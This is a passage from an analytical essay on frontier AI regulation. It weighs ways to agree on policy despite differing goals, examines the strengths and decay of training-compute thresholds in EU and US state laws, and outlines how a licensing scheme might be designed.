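The first legislator used to want weaker inspectors than the state already had. She now wants slightly stronger ones, so all three support the small bill. But the larger bill goes further than she now wants, so she votes against it. The method can identify changes in what people should want. Working out a vote on a particular bill also requires knowing where each person started and what the current law is.

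Bostrom and colleagues accept that the approach works only if there are patterns across different views. If advanced AI had different implications for every ideology, the approach would produce only a lookup table with a separate answer for each person. They also exclude some patterns. If AI gave two rivals stronger reasons to attack each other, "attack more" would be a shared direction, but neither rival would want both of them to follow it.

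Directions can also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want governance that can act fast, but they also worry that advanced AI could undermine consent, political participation and accountability. An emergency power to stop a training run without a hearing would allow fast action but add to that worry. The recommended directions do not settle how much of one goal to give up for the other. These directions also give someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming no reason to change policy.

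### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

Lawmakers often agree on a particular measure without sharing a direction, by leaving their reasons out of it. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) say such agreement made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and they recommend it between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. Both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, for example, one because it harms voters now and the other because a misinformed society would handle later dangers badly. Stix and Maas think the method fits when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical need is urgent.

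A supporter of an international treaty might welcome a duty to report serious AI incidents because she expects the reports to alarm people, while a supporter of light regulation might welcome it because he expects them to be reassuring. If both also value the duty's immediate effects, such as helping officials respond to accidents, they can vote for it together.

The case is different if each of them thinks the duty is a net burden in the short term and accepts it only for what it will lead to later. The same law can't lead to both the treaty and lighter rules, so at least one of them is voting for something that will make things worse by their own standards. If neither regime arrives, both of them are. Support from people with opposite views is therefore weak evidence that a measure is good.

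The two supporters may also start to disagree when the first reports arrive. Suppose a year passes with no reports of serious incidents. Both began the year thinking there was a 50% chance that the risks were serious, and both think a quiet year was 90% likely if they were not. He expects serious risks to produce warning signs, so he thinks a quiet year was only 20% likely if the risks were serious. She expects companies to miss the signs, or disaster to come without any, so she puts that chance at 80%. By Bayes' rule, his estimate that the risks are serious falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.90), or about 18%, and hers falls to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.90), or about 47%. He now wants to repeal the duty and she wants to strengthen it, even though they began with the same estimate and saw the same evidence.

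Stix and Maas warn that these agreements are brittle in this way because the parties never worked out when they would stop agreeing. The two supporters could reduce the danger by settling some of this in advance. For instance, they could agree that a quiet year is reassuring only if an outsider has checked that the companies report what happens. They would then have to settle a little of the theory they wanted to avoid, but much less than in a debate about treaties.

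Stix and Maas also call incompletely theorised agreement a stopgap. People who settle early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led them all to prefer another. If they agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", they have postponed the argument without agreeing on a policy. The method can justify passing a specific reporting duty this year, but it gives no basis for deciding how to amend the duty or what should follow it.

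### Getting better at getting better

Barrett proposes giving up the distant goal and asking how a reform affects the ability to make further improvements. In his terms, a reform makes an institutional arrangement more "progressive" if it raises the probability and speed of continued improvement, whatever the later improvements turn out to be.

According to Barrett, this requires ways to learn what rules do, such as monitoring them and keeping records that others can use. It also requires ways to act on what people learn, so that successful rules stay and failed ones go. A rule that works should be fairly hard to remove, so this doesn't mean keeping every option open. A regulator that could add requirements but never drop them would have only half of what Barrett wants.

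The state laws illustrate how the learning might work. If a developer has to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, officials could compare the two reports to see whether the early one contained anything useful. Barrett discusses polycentric views, which hold that different jurisdictions should try different rules and learn from one another.

But such experiments work less well for frontier AI, because a company usually trains one model for all its customers. An audit that Illinois requires could change how the company behaves in California too. If accidents then declined in both states, comparing the two would suggest that the audit had achieved nothing.

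Barrett also points out that politicians have reasons to avoid learning. They exaggerate what a reform will do to get it passed, and then have little interest in measuring its effects. So it makes sense for sponsors to write monitoring into the original bill, before anyone knows the results and has a reason to hide them.

Barrett argues that reformers can look for short-term improvements, such as better records or less biased monitoring, in the same way that they look for solutions to other problems, without identifying the most progressive arrangement possible. This is a reply to the objection that progressiveness is as hard to forecast as progress towards an ideal. The reply is plausible for many choices between versions of a rule. If two reporting duties differ only in that officials under one of them publish usable data and can correct mistakes, that one is better, and people with very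 different goals can accept this.

The company lawyer and the safety advocate may agree on little else about whether a policy is an improvement, because improvement is always judged by some standard, and Barrett treats the effect of deep moral disagreement on progressiveness as an open question. A legislature that can easily revise AI rules can also easily repeal them. The lawyer sees that flexibility as allowing useful correction, while the advocate may see it as a way for companies to remove safeguards one at a time.

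Trial and error also requires errors that people can survive and correct. Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who haven't accepted them. This would exclude leaving one state without safeguards to see whether a model there helps someone make a biological weapon. For the worst risks, progressiveness supports learning from near misses, simulations and controlled tests, but not waiting for a disaster to learn from.

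### A licence that leads two ways

Requiring a licence for the largest training runs would bring a country much closer to having a regulator that can refuse them, since licensing provides most of the legal power such a regulator needs. It might also make an international treaty less likely. Officials who have just gained the power to decide may not want to share it with foreign inspectors, and companies that hold licences may not want to apply twice.

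The formula from the previous section can handle disputed goals if it has a separate term for each one. Suppose the licence raises the chance of an effective national regulator from 0.30 to 0.40 and lowers the chance of a treaty from 0.10 to 0.07. Leaving aside its immediate effects, the net gain is 0.10 times the value of the regulator minus 0.03 times the value of the treaty, which is positive only if the treaty is worth less than about 3.3 times as much as the regulator. People who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about the direction. The licence is a step forwards for someone who thinks the treaty is worth twice as much as the regulator, but a step backwards for someone who values it at ten times as much, perhaps because she thinks national rules are nearly useless without a treaty.

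None of the three methods can remove that disagreement. The vector field contains arrows that point in opposite directions, and there is no incompletely theorised agreement because the two sides disagree about the measure itself. Progressiveness helps a little with the design. A licence would do less damage to the treaty's prospects if officials had to justify it in published decisions and a later treaty body could take it over. Both people could support the licence if these features kept the chance of a treaty at 0.10. Otherwise, a legislator would have to decide how much a treaty is worth.

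### Better on one measure and worse on another

People might try to avoid arguing about goals by listing the qualities that any good regime should have and checking whether a rule improves them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses six, taken from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** those who are subject to decisions get public reasons that they could reasonably accept.
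- **Accountability:** an independent body can find out what the governed party did, make it explain itself and impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** someone outside has the authority to correct or stop the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** authority lies at the lowest level that can exercise it well.
- **Institutional resilience:** the arrangement can cope with stress, and one failure does not bring down the whole.

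Rost rates six existing arrangements on each dimension as strong, adequate, strained or failing. They include US regulation of medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, the UK's AI Security Institute and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. The Security Institute, for example, is adequate on accountability, strained on legitimacy and failing on corrigibility, because it can't make a company change or withhold a model.

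Suppose a legislature replaces a duty to publish safety frameworks with a stricter system. An expert agency sets standards using secret tests, and developers must hand over their results, defend their decisions before the agency and pay large fines if they fall short. This makes developers much more accountable. But the agency can't explain its standards in public without revealing to attackers which weaknesses it tests for, so the people subject to its decisions can no longer judge the reasons for them. An analyst using Rost's scale might move accountability from strained to strong and legitimacy from adequate to strained.

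Two steps up and one step down can't be added into a net gain, because the ratings only give an order, and the distance from strained to adequate may differ between the two dimensions. Rost also treats each dimension as a necessary condition of legitimate authority, so strength on one doesn't make up for failure on another. The list is more useful for identifying which dimension got worse and suggesting repairs. For example, the agency might publish its reasons after two years, or explain them in private to an elected committee.

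Without weights on the six dimensions, one arrangement clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Rost's six arrangements make 15 pairs. Six pairs have a clear winner, and in eight each arrangement is better on at least one dimension. The remaining pair, the EU AI Act and the use of risk-assessment software in American criminal sentencing, has identical ratings, which suggests that the scale is coarse.

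Even the Security Institute isn't clearly better than the voluntary commitments. It does better on five dimensions, but Rost rates the companies' corrigibility as strained rather than failing because they can at least correct themselves. He says a reviewer could reasonably rate it as failing, and that this one change would make the Institute clearly better. All the ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses for others to test.

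### A quick route and a slow one

People who want exactly the same regime can still disagree about direction if one route is faster and another is more likely to succeed eventually. Of the two campaigns for a licensing authority in the previous section, the ambitious one has a 20% chance of success by 2030 and no chance after that, while the gradual one has a 5% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Which looks better depends on whether they are compared at 2030 or 2040, and it is hard to defend either date as the right one.

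A better approach is to estimate the chance that success in 2040 would come too late, because a disaster had already happened or nobody could control the technology any more. The table shows each campaign's chance of producing an authority in time, assuming that the chance of one of these happening is the same in each year after 2030 and that all the gradual campaign's later successes arrive in 2040.

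| Yearly chance that it becomes too late | Ambitious campaign | Gradual campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% | 21% |
| 15% | 20% | 14% |

The campaigns are equally good when the yearly chance is about 10.4%. The gradual campaign is 15 percentage points behind in 2030 and gains 45 points afterwards, so it is better only if there is more than a one in three chance that 2040 is still in time. The calculation ignores any good an authority would do during the 2030s. Counting that would favour the ambitious campaign and lower the break-even yearly chance.

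Progressiveness doesn't settle the matter, because Barrett defines it by both probability and speed, so it contains the same conflict. But stating a yearly figure makes the disagreement easier to examine. Someone who says 3% and someone who says 15% should choose different campaigns even if they agree completely about politics. They need to argue about how quickly AI is becoming dangerous, and model evaluations and incidents provide more direct evidence about that than about the best form of government.

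The answer also depends on what happens after a defeat. The ambitious campaign does badly in this example partly because failure permanently ends its chances. If a defeat in 2030 still left a 30% chance of success by 2040, the ambitious campaign would be the better choice once the yearly risk passed about 3.3%. So before choosing it, organisers should find out whether their allies would return with a smaller bill after a defeat, or whether legislators would conclude that licensing was finished.

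## Do compute thresholds work as a first stage?

The European Union and the three American states all use training compute to decide which developers have special duties. Any later stage built on these laws will start from the companies and models they cover, so it matters whether compute thresholds identify the right ones and how long they will keep doing so.

### From a training run to a legal duty

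A developer estimates how many operations a training run takes and compares the total with the legal threshold. If the total is higher, the duties apply.

For most language models, the estimate needs only two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So:

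training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the state laws' threshold of 10^26. The developer could increase the training data to 41 trillion tokens before any of the state laws applied.

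The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many current models is a fraction of the total. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token takes about 9 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens, just under the EU threshold. Counting the full trillion would give a figure ten times as high.

Outsiders can check the total from the number of chips used and how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model would occupy 10,000 such chips for 19 weeks, or for most of a year at 40% of full speed. A cloud company renting out the chips could notice a job of that size without learning how the model works.

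Comparing the total with the threshold is harder, because lawmakers have to decide which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. The state laws also count later fine-tuning, and a recital of the EU act adds the computation used to generate artificial training data. The choice mattered little in 2024, when training after the first run usually added about 1%. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total and expect its share to grow. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 15% of its total comes from later training, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. California would treat this as a frontier model, but under Heim and Koessler's method it would fall below the threshold.

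Crossing the threshold also has different consequences in different places. A developer above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users. In the three states, whether a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model depends only on its compute.

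### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a proxy for risk rests on three correlations. Models trained with more compute generally have a lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them in more harmful ways and rely on them more heavily. Each correlation is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

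They recommend compute thresholds anyway because the better measures come too late or are too easy to dispute. A company can estimate compute before it starts training, but it can't test what a model can do until the model exists. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a test's result, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that it is absent. A company might also choose the tests on which its model looks safest. Cheating on compute is harder, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model.

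Using more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level did not apply to universities or most start-ups.

They therefore want compute to serve as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards were needed. Officials could require some precautions before the results were available, such as protecting the model from theft, but should lift them if the model proved harmless. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it creates, but its size does not determine what it must do about them.

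*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. If companies only have to register, a badly placed threshold means that some of them do unnecessary paperwork, which is a small burden given that the government otherwise can't see who is building what. Rules that restrict how companies deploy a model need a more careful analysis of costs and benefits.

This defence works much better for harmless models above the line than for dangerous ones below it. Suppose that companies release 200 models in a year, ten of which could help someone carry out a serious attack, and that 40 models are above the line, including nine of the ten. Officials then have only those 40 to examine, and capability tests clear the 31 harmless ones, but nobody examines the tenth dangerous model. If better training methods bring three more dangerous models below the line the following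 year, improving the capability tests won't help, because nobody has to run them on those models. The filter argument therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models need little compute.

### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks many such models exist and more will soon follow. She concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer whose policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay. Cohere has an interest in where thresholds are set, but her arguments don't depend on that interest.

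No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 as its compute threshold. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular ability. Without such a prediction, there is little reason to prefer either number to one a few times larger or smaller. Heim and Koessler say they are very uncertain about the right level, but they think a filter can work despite this.

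Hooker also shows that small models have improved quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and many much larger models now score worse than the best small ones. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence that compute is, because a small model trained on more data can take more compute than a large one. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while one with 180 billion parameters and 0.4 trillion tokens takes 4.3 × 10^23. Some of the small models that beat larger ones may therefore have used more compute in training. Better data and methods also helped, as Hooker documents, but we can't tell how much from the leaderboard alone.

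Her points about what to count are harder to answer. Many products pass a request through several models in turn, and the rules she examined didn't specify whether to add up the models' compute. One company may also publish a model that another trains further, leaving nobody with a record of the total compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological data, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

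Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with an index that combines compute with several tests of ability and risk, and would examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. The index would probably rank finished models better than compute does. But a regulator couldn't use it to decide, before training begins, which runs to watch, and Heim and Koessler need compute mainly for that purpose. A government could use compute to decide who must give notice of a training run, and the index to decide which finished models to study closely.

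### Capability that comes from elsewhere

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to remain limited. They accepted estimates that these could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but doubted that they would let a model skip several generations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which worked through a question at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a smaller version almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Other leading developers soon adopted the approach.

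Much of the improvement came from computation at the time of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold might match one above it if run for long enough. But an older model such as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation, because extra thinking eventually stops helping until researchers find better ways to use it.

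Adding the computation at the time of use to the training total would not solve the problem. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Reasoning that runs to 10 million tokens uses about 2 × 10^18, which may be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one but is still only a fifty-millionth of 10^26. The total across all customers would be much larger, but it would measure the model's popularity. A lawmaker would need a threshold that depended on how someone used the model, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a different and more difficult kind of rule. It suggests that a second, lower training threshold might make the approach workable. The lower threshold could apply only to models that developers run with unusually large amounts of computing,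 though "unusually large" would still need a definition.

Distillation creates a different gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main threats to thresholds, together with fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of its original training. (The 10% to 20% above describes the heavier reinforcement learning inside leading companies.)

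Whether a student model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which operations officials count. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold. If a teacher with a trillion parameters wrote those tokens, generating them took another 10^25. The EU's recital counts these operations too, so the student's total is 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If officials also counted the teacher's training, every student of a frontier model would be classed as a frontier model, including many that could do very little.

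These gaps matter less for the leading companies than for others. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's thresholds, so a company like OpenAI will be subject to the laws whatever it does with its smaller models. The laws are most likely to miss companies that make only small models, by distillation or by building on someone else's work. Supporters of the state laws can reasonably accept that gap if they mainly want to monitor the most powerful models, but not if they want to know about every model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

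### How a fixed line goes out of date

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The table shows how much compute a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would require later, at two assumed rates of improvement.

| Years from now | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
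| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed to reach the capability falls below the state threshold almost immediately, and below the EU threshold after about 25 months at the threefold rate or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

The true rate is uncertain. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from image recognition, where the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the price of computing halved every two years, cheaper chips account for a factor of four and better methods for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7-fold a year. That is close to the threefold column, but it comes from one task and predates the present generation of models. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured such gains, and no agreement on which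 measure of performance to use. A legislature should therefore plan for a wide range of rates.

Computing also becomes cheaper. If its price halves about every two years, as Heim and Koessler report for the chips used in machine learning, the $70 million run would cost about $26 million after three years. At the threefold rate, a developer could by then get the same capability for about $1 million. The threshold would therefore apply to more and more companies with modest budgets, while the capability that originally worried lawmakers became available to companies using far less compute than the threshold.

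Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They project the world's total AI computing, which grows about fourfold a year in their central case, and estimate how much of it goes into training. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They run the forecast 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

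| Line | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10^26 operations | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from the same years. Their database also omits less notable models, which biases the medians downwards. But the July 2026 comparison on Mondaq found only a handful of models above 10^26, while the forecast was at least 12 by the end of that year. Either growth has been slower than they expected or outsiders are missing models whose developers keep their compute secret. The figures also include models that companies never offer in Europe or the United States, so they are not a direct count of the models the laws will cover.

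Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. With the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, the medians imply about 34 new models in 2028 alone. A steady workload would greatly help a small agency. But one company's giant training run could release its competitors from their duties. If the largest model grew from 5 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^27, a new model with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it would be just as dangerous as it would have been a month earlier. Developers would also need to know their rivals' compute to work out the threshold, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the resulting threshold.

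Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch abilities that no earlier model had should rise with the frontier, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler add that the latter need not fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society may learn to defend itself. Better vaccines or more secure software could make a dangerous ability fairly harmless later.

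### When the measure itself stops working

The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule that relies on a proxy and fails because the proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. An imperfect proxy can still be useful. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The mismatch becomes a problem when it is so large that the rule misses much of what it was meant to cover or burdens many people for no reason.

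A 1992 American law failed in the first way. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders, so it required manufacturers of digital recording devices to pay royalties and limit repeated copying. But the law's definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When portable MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law did not cover them because they copied music from hard drives, and the law was obsolete within six years.

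Export controls on supercomputers are a closer comparison for compute thresholds. In 1991 the United States restricted sales of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers became faster, officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. Officials updated the limit often, but by the late 1990s buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Limits on single machines could not prevent this, yet the government kept using the measure until 2006.

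AI developers may be doing something similar when they run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a system is safer than one large model just because each part took less compute to train. If they are right, a law that lets officials change the threshold but not what it measures could run into the same problem as the supercomputer controls.

### Who can move the line

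The procedures for updating thresholds differ mainly in who has to agree.

| Rule | How the definition changes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission adopts a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block | The line stays at 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | A state department makes recommendations each year, and the Legislature decides | The line stays at 10^26 |
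| Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate | Congress passes a joint resolution | The definition stays as it was |
| 2026 US executive order | An official decides | The official's last definition stands |
| Frontier-linked line, as in Kumar and Manning | It follows the largest model automatically | It keeps moving |

The EU's process for updating its thresholds has the most useful combination of speed and range. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend them when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and also lets it supplement them with benchmarks and other indicators. But the instruction is flawed. Heim and Koessler note that it mentions improvements in hardware efficiency, which let more companies reach the threshold but do not make a model trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous. It also omits what they consider the best reason for an update, new evidence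 about which models are risky.

California separates technical advice from the decision, which has the advantage of keeping elected representatives responsible for the law's scope. But a recommendation made in January may wait months for a bill, and the developers it would affect can lobby against it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, agencies often treat periodic reviews as box-ticking exercises, although many experts recommend well-run ones. The department's first report would be more useful if, along with a new threshold, it gave examples of models that the definition wrongly included or missed.

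The joint resolution in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is harder to obtain, because both houses must pass it and the president must normally sign it. This helps prevent a single official from overregulating companies or exempting most of the industry, but it also means a small group of opponents could keep an outdated definition in place for years. If Congress took three years to agree and training became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with the threshold amount of compute would by then be as capable as one that needs 27 times as much today.

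The 2026 executive order has the opposite problem. One official can respond to a new training method within weeks, but can narrow the definition just as quickly under industry pressure. A later president can also revoke the order. Biden's 2023 order sensibly told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, but that instruction lapsed with the rest of the order.

A legislature could combine these approaches by letting an agency change the definition unless lawmakers vote to stop it. An update would then take effect even if lawmakers were slow to act. The agency would have to publish its reasons and state which risk the threshold is meant to track, because otherwise neither lawmakers nor courts could judge whether the change served the law's purpose.

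### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, which would avoid most of these problems. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be, saying they are uncertain and might not fully agree. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the proposal.

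They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, and that generalist lawmakers find companies easier to keep track of. A company-based law could also cover dangers not tied to a single model, such as a disloyal employee, a stolen training method or a powerful system that a company uses only internally. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on what all its systems can do, and tell the regulator before any decision likely to produce a large gain in ability.

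The state laws already do this in part, since their heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think mixed triggers of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step. But thresholds based on revenue and on research spending cover different companies, as three invented developers show.

| Developer | Under the state laws | Under a $1 billion research trigger |
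|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion of investors' money on research, has little revenue, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Spends $3 billion on research, has $10 billion in revenue, keeps every model below 10^26 but uses heavy reinforcement learning | Not covered | Covered |
| Spends $50 million, distils a capable model with 5 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

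The research trigger does better on the first two, which are the most important companies for a frontier law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would miss companies like the third if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. They have no good answer for that situation and suspect that strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They would instead have governments invest heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack, while continuing to supervise the largest developers.

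A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splitting to be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. The definition of research may cause more trouble. Their sample text covers work that aims at, or could foreseeably produce, reasoning comparable to a typical human's. A company with a large robotics or advertising business could argue for years about how much of its budget fits that definition. Spending is also only a proxy for danger, and as training becomes cheaper, the same budget will buy more dangerous abilities. Still, a $1 billion threshold for research spending will probably identify the leading developers for longer than any particular number of operations.

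A company's continuing duties could therefore depend on its spending, while its duty to give notice of a training run would depend on the compute involved. A smaller company planning an unusually large run would still have to notify the regulator, and a large company couldn't escape supervision by training its models more efficiently.

### What later stages inherit

The most certain benefit of a threshold is a list of the companies that a later regulator would have to deal with. The filings in New York and Illinois will provide such a list, which a licensing authority or treaty inspectorate would otherwise have to compile first.

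A threshold can also give officials experience, if its duties bring them into contact with real models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, closely supervise how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn what works. They assume that officials are at first better at judging a company's practices than at designing detailed requirements. This sequence suits a crude threshold, which only has to determine which companies officials will study. But this approach depends on close supervision and on governments urgently building their own expertise. Officials who only file the safety frameworks that companies send them will not be much better prepared to write rules after five years. Hooker adds that safety institutes would learn more easily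 from a predictable number of models each year, which a fixed threshold doesn't provide.

The information collected under a compute threshold is more useful the better the threshold identifies risky models. If officials see reports only about models trained with enormous amounts of compute, they may conclude that accidents mostly involve such models. Legislators could then cite that pattern as a reason to keep the threshold, even though the threshold produced it. Occasional tests of models below the threshold would guard against this. A government laboratory could run them on publicly available models without imposing any new duty on developers.

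A compute threshold can also become hard to change. Biden's 2023 order set one at 10^26 to cover models that did not yet exist, and as late as July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. The order was later revoked, but such models now exist, and three states use the same number to decide which companies have duties. Developers just below the threshold have a reason to oppose lowering it, and those just above it have a reason to ask for a higher one. Neither group has much reason to want a better measure if it has already planned its training runs around this one.

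A compute threshold may also influence decisions that lawmakers never meant it to affect. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even under existing laws that contain no threshold. A company whose model had helped someone carry out an attack could then argue that it had no reason to expect danger because the model was trained with well under 10^26 operations. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that a model below the threshold is not presumed safe.

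A compute threshold that is good enough for registration may be much too crude for licensing. If it wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in a few forms under a registration rule, but a licensing rule could keep the model off the market for months. Licensing would also give a company just above the threshold much more reason to redesign its training to get below it. Officials who want to add a power to refuse licences should therefore expect to need capability tests that can justify a refusal, and should develop them during the first stage.

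## Would licensing lead to a fuller regime or take its place?

Under the state laws, each developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. A licensing law would give that decision to someone else. People who want a regulator that can block a release tend to see licensing as the last step towards one, but licensing schemes vary widely, and some could make a stronger regime harder to reach.

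### The parts of a licensing scheme

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments needed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a way to make developers comply. To secure compliance, they considered giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers and requiring a licence to deploy frontier models or even to develop them. Legislators have since taken up registration and reporting. A licensing law is harder to write because lawmakers have to settle several questions that a reporting law can leave open.

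One question for lawmakers is who must apply for a licence. Compute thresholds are the usual answer, but lawmakers must also decide whether a company that retrains someone else's frontier model needs a separate licence for the result.

The timing of approval matters more. If approval came before training, as in Belfield's plan, a developer would submit evidence about the model's expected capabilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Officials could then stop a dangerous run before anyone could steal the model or use it inside the company, but they would be judging only a plan. If they wait until release, they can test the model itself, but by then the developer has paid for training and may have used the model internally for months.

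Lawmakers also need a standard for passing, because without one, a duty to undergo tests is only a duty to hand over information. Under the release gate that Belfield describes, officials could approve or refuse a release, or ask for more tests, extra safeguards or further training.

The law must also settle what happens if officials fail to decide. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. In 1962 Congress made companies wait for approval, so a drug stayed off the market if officials failed to decide.

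A company that loses a decision also needs a quick appeal to an independent body, to protect it against mistakes and grudges. But if an appeal automatically suspends the decision, the company can release the model before the appeal is decided. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall the copies.

Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed certifying whole countries instead. An international organisation would check whether each country supervised its AI developers properly. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips. Governments have not set up such an organisation. Belfield's plan for an international agency would similarly allow only countries with certified rules to import advanced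 chips. Certifying countries would reduce the conflict described earlier between a national licence and a treaty, because national officials would still decide about each model and foreign inspectors would check only how well they did it.

### What the American proposals would do

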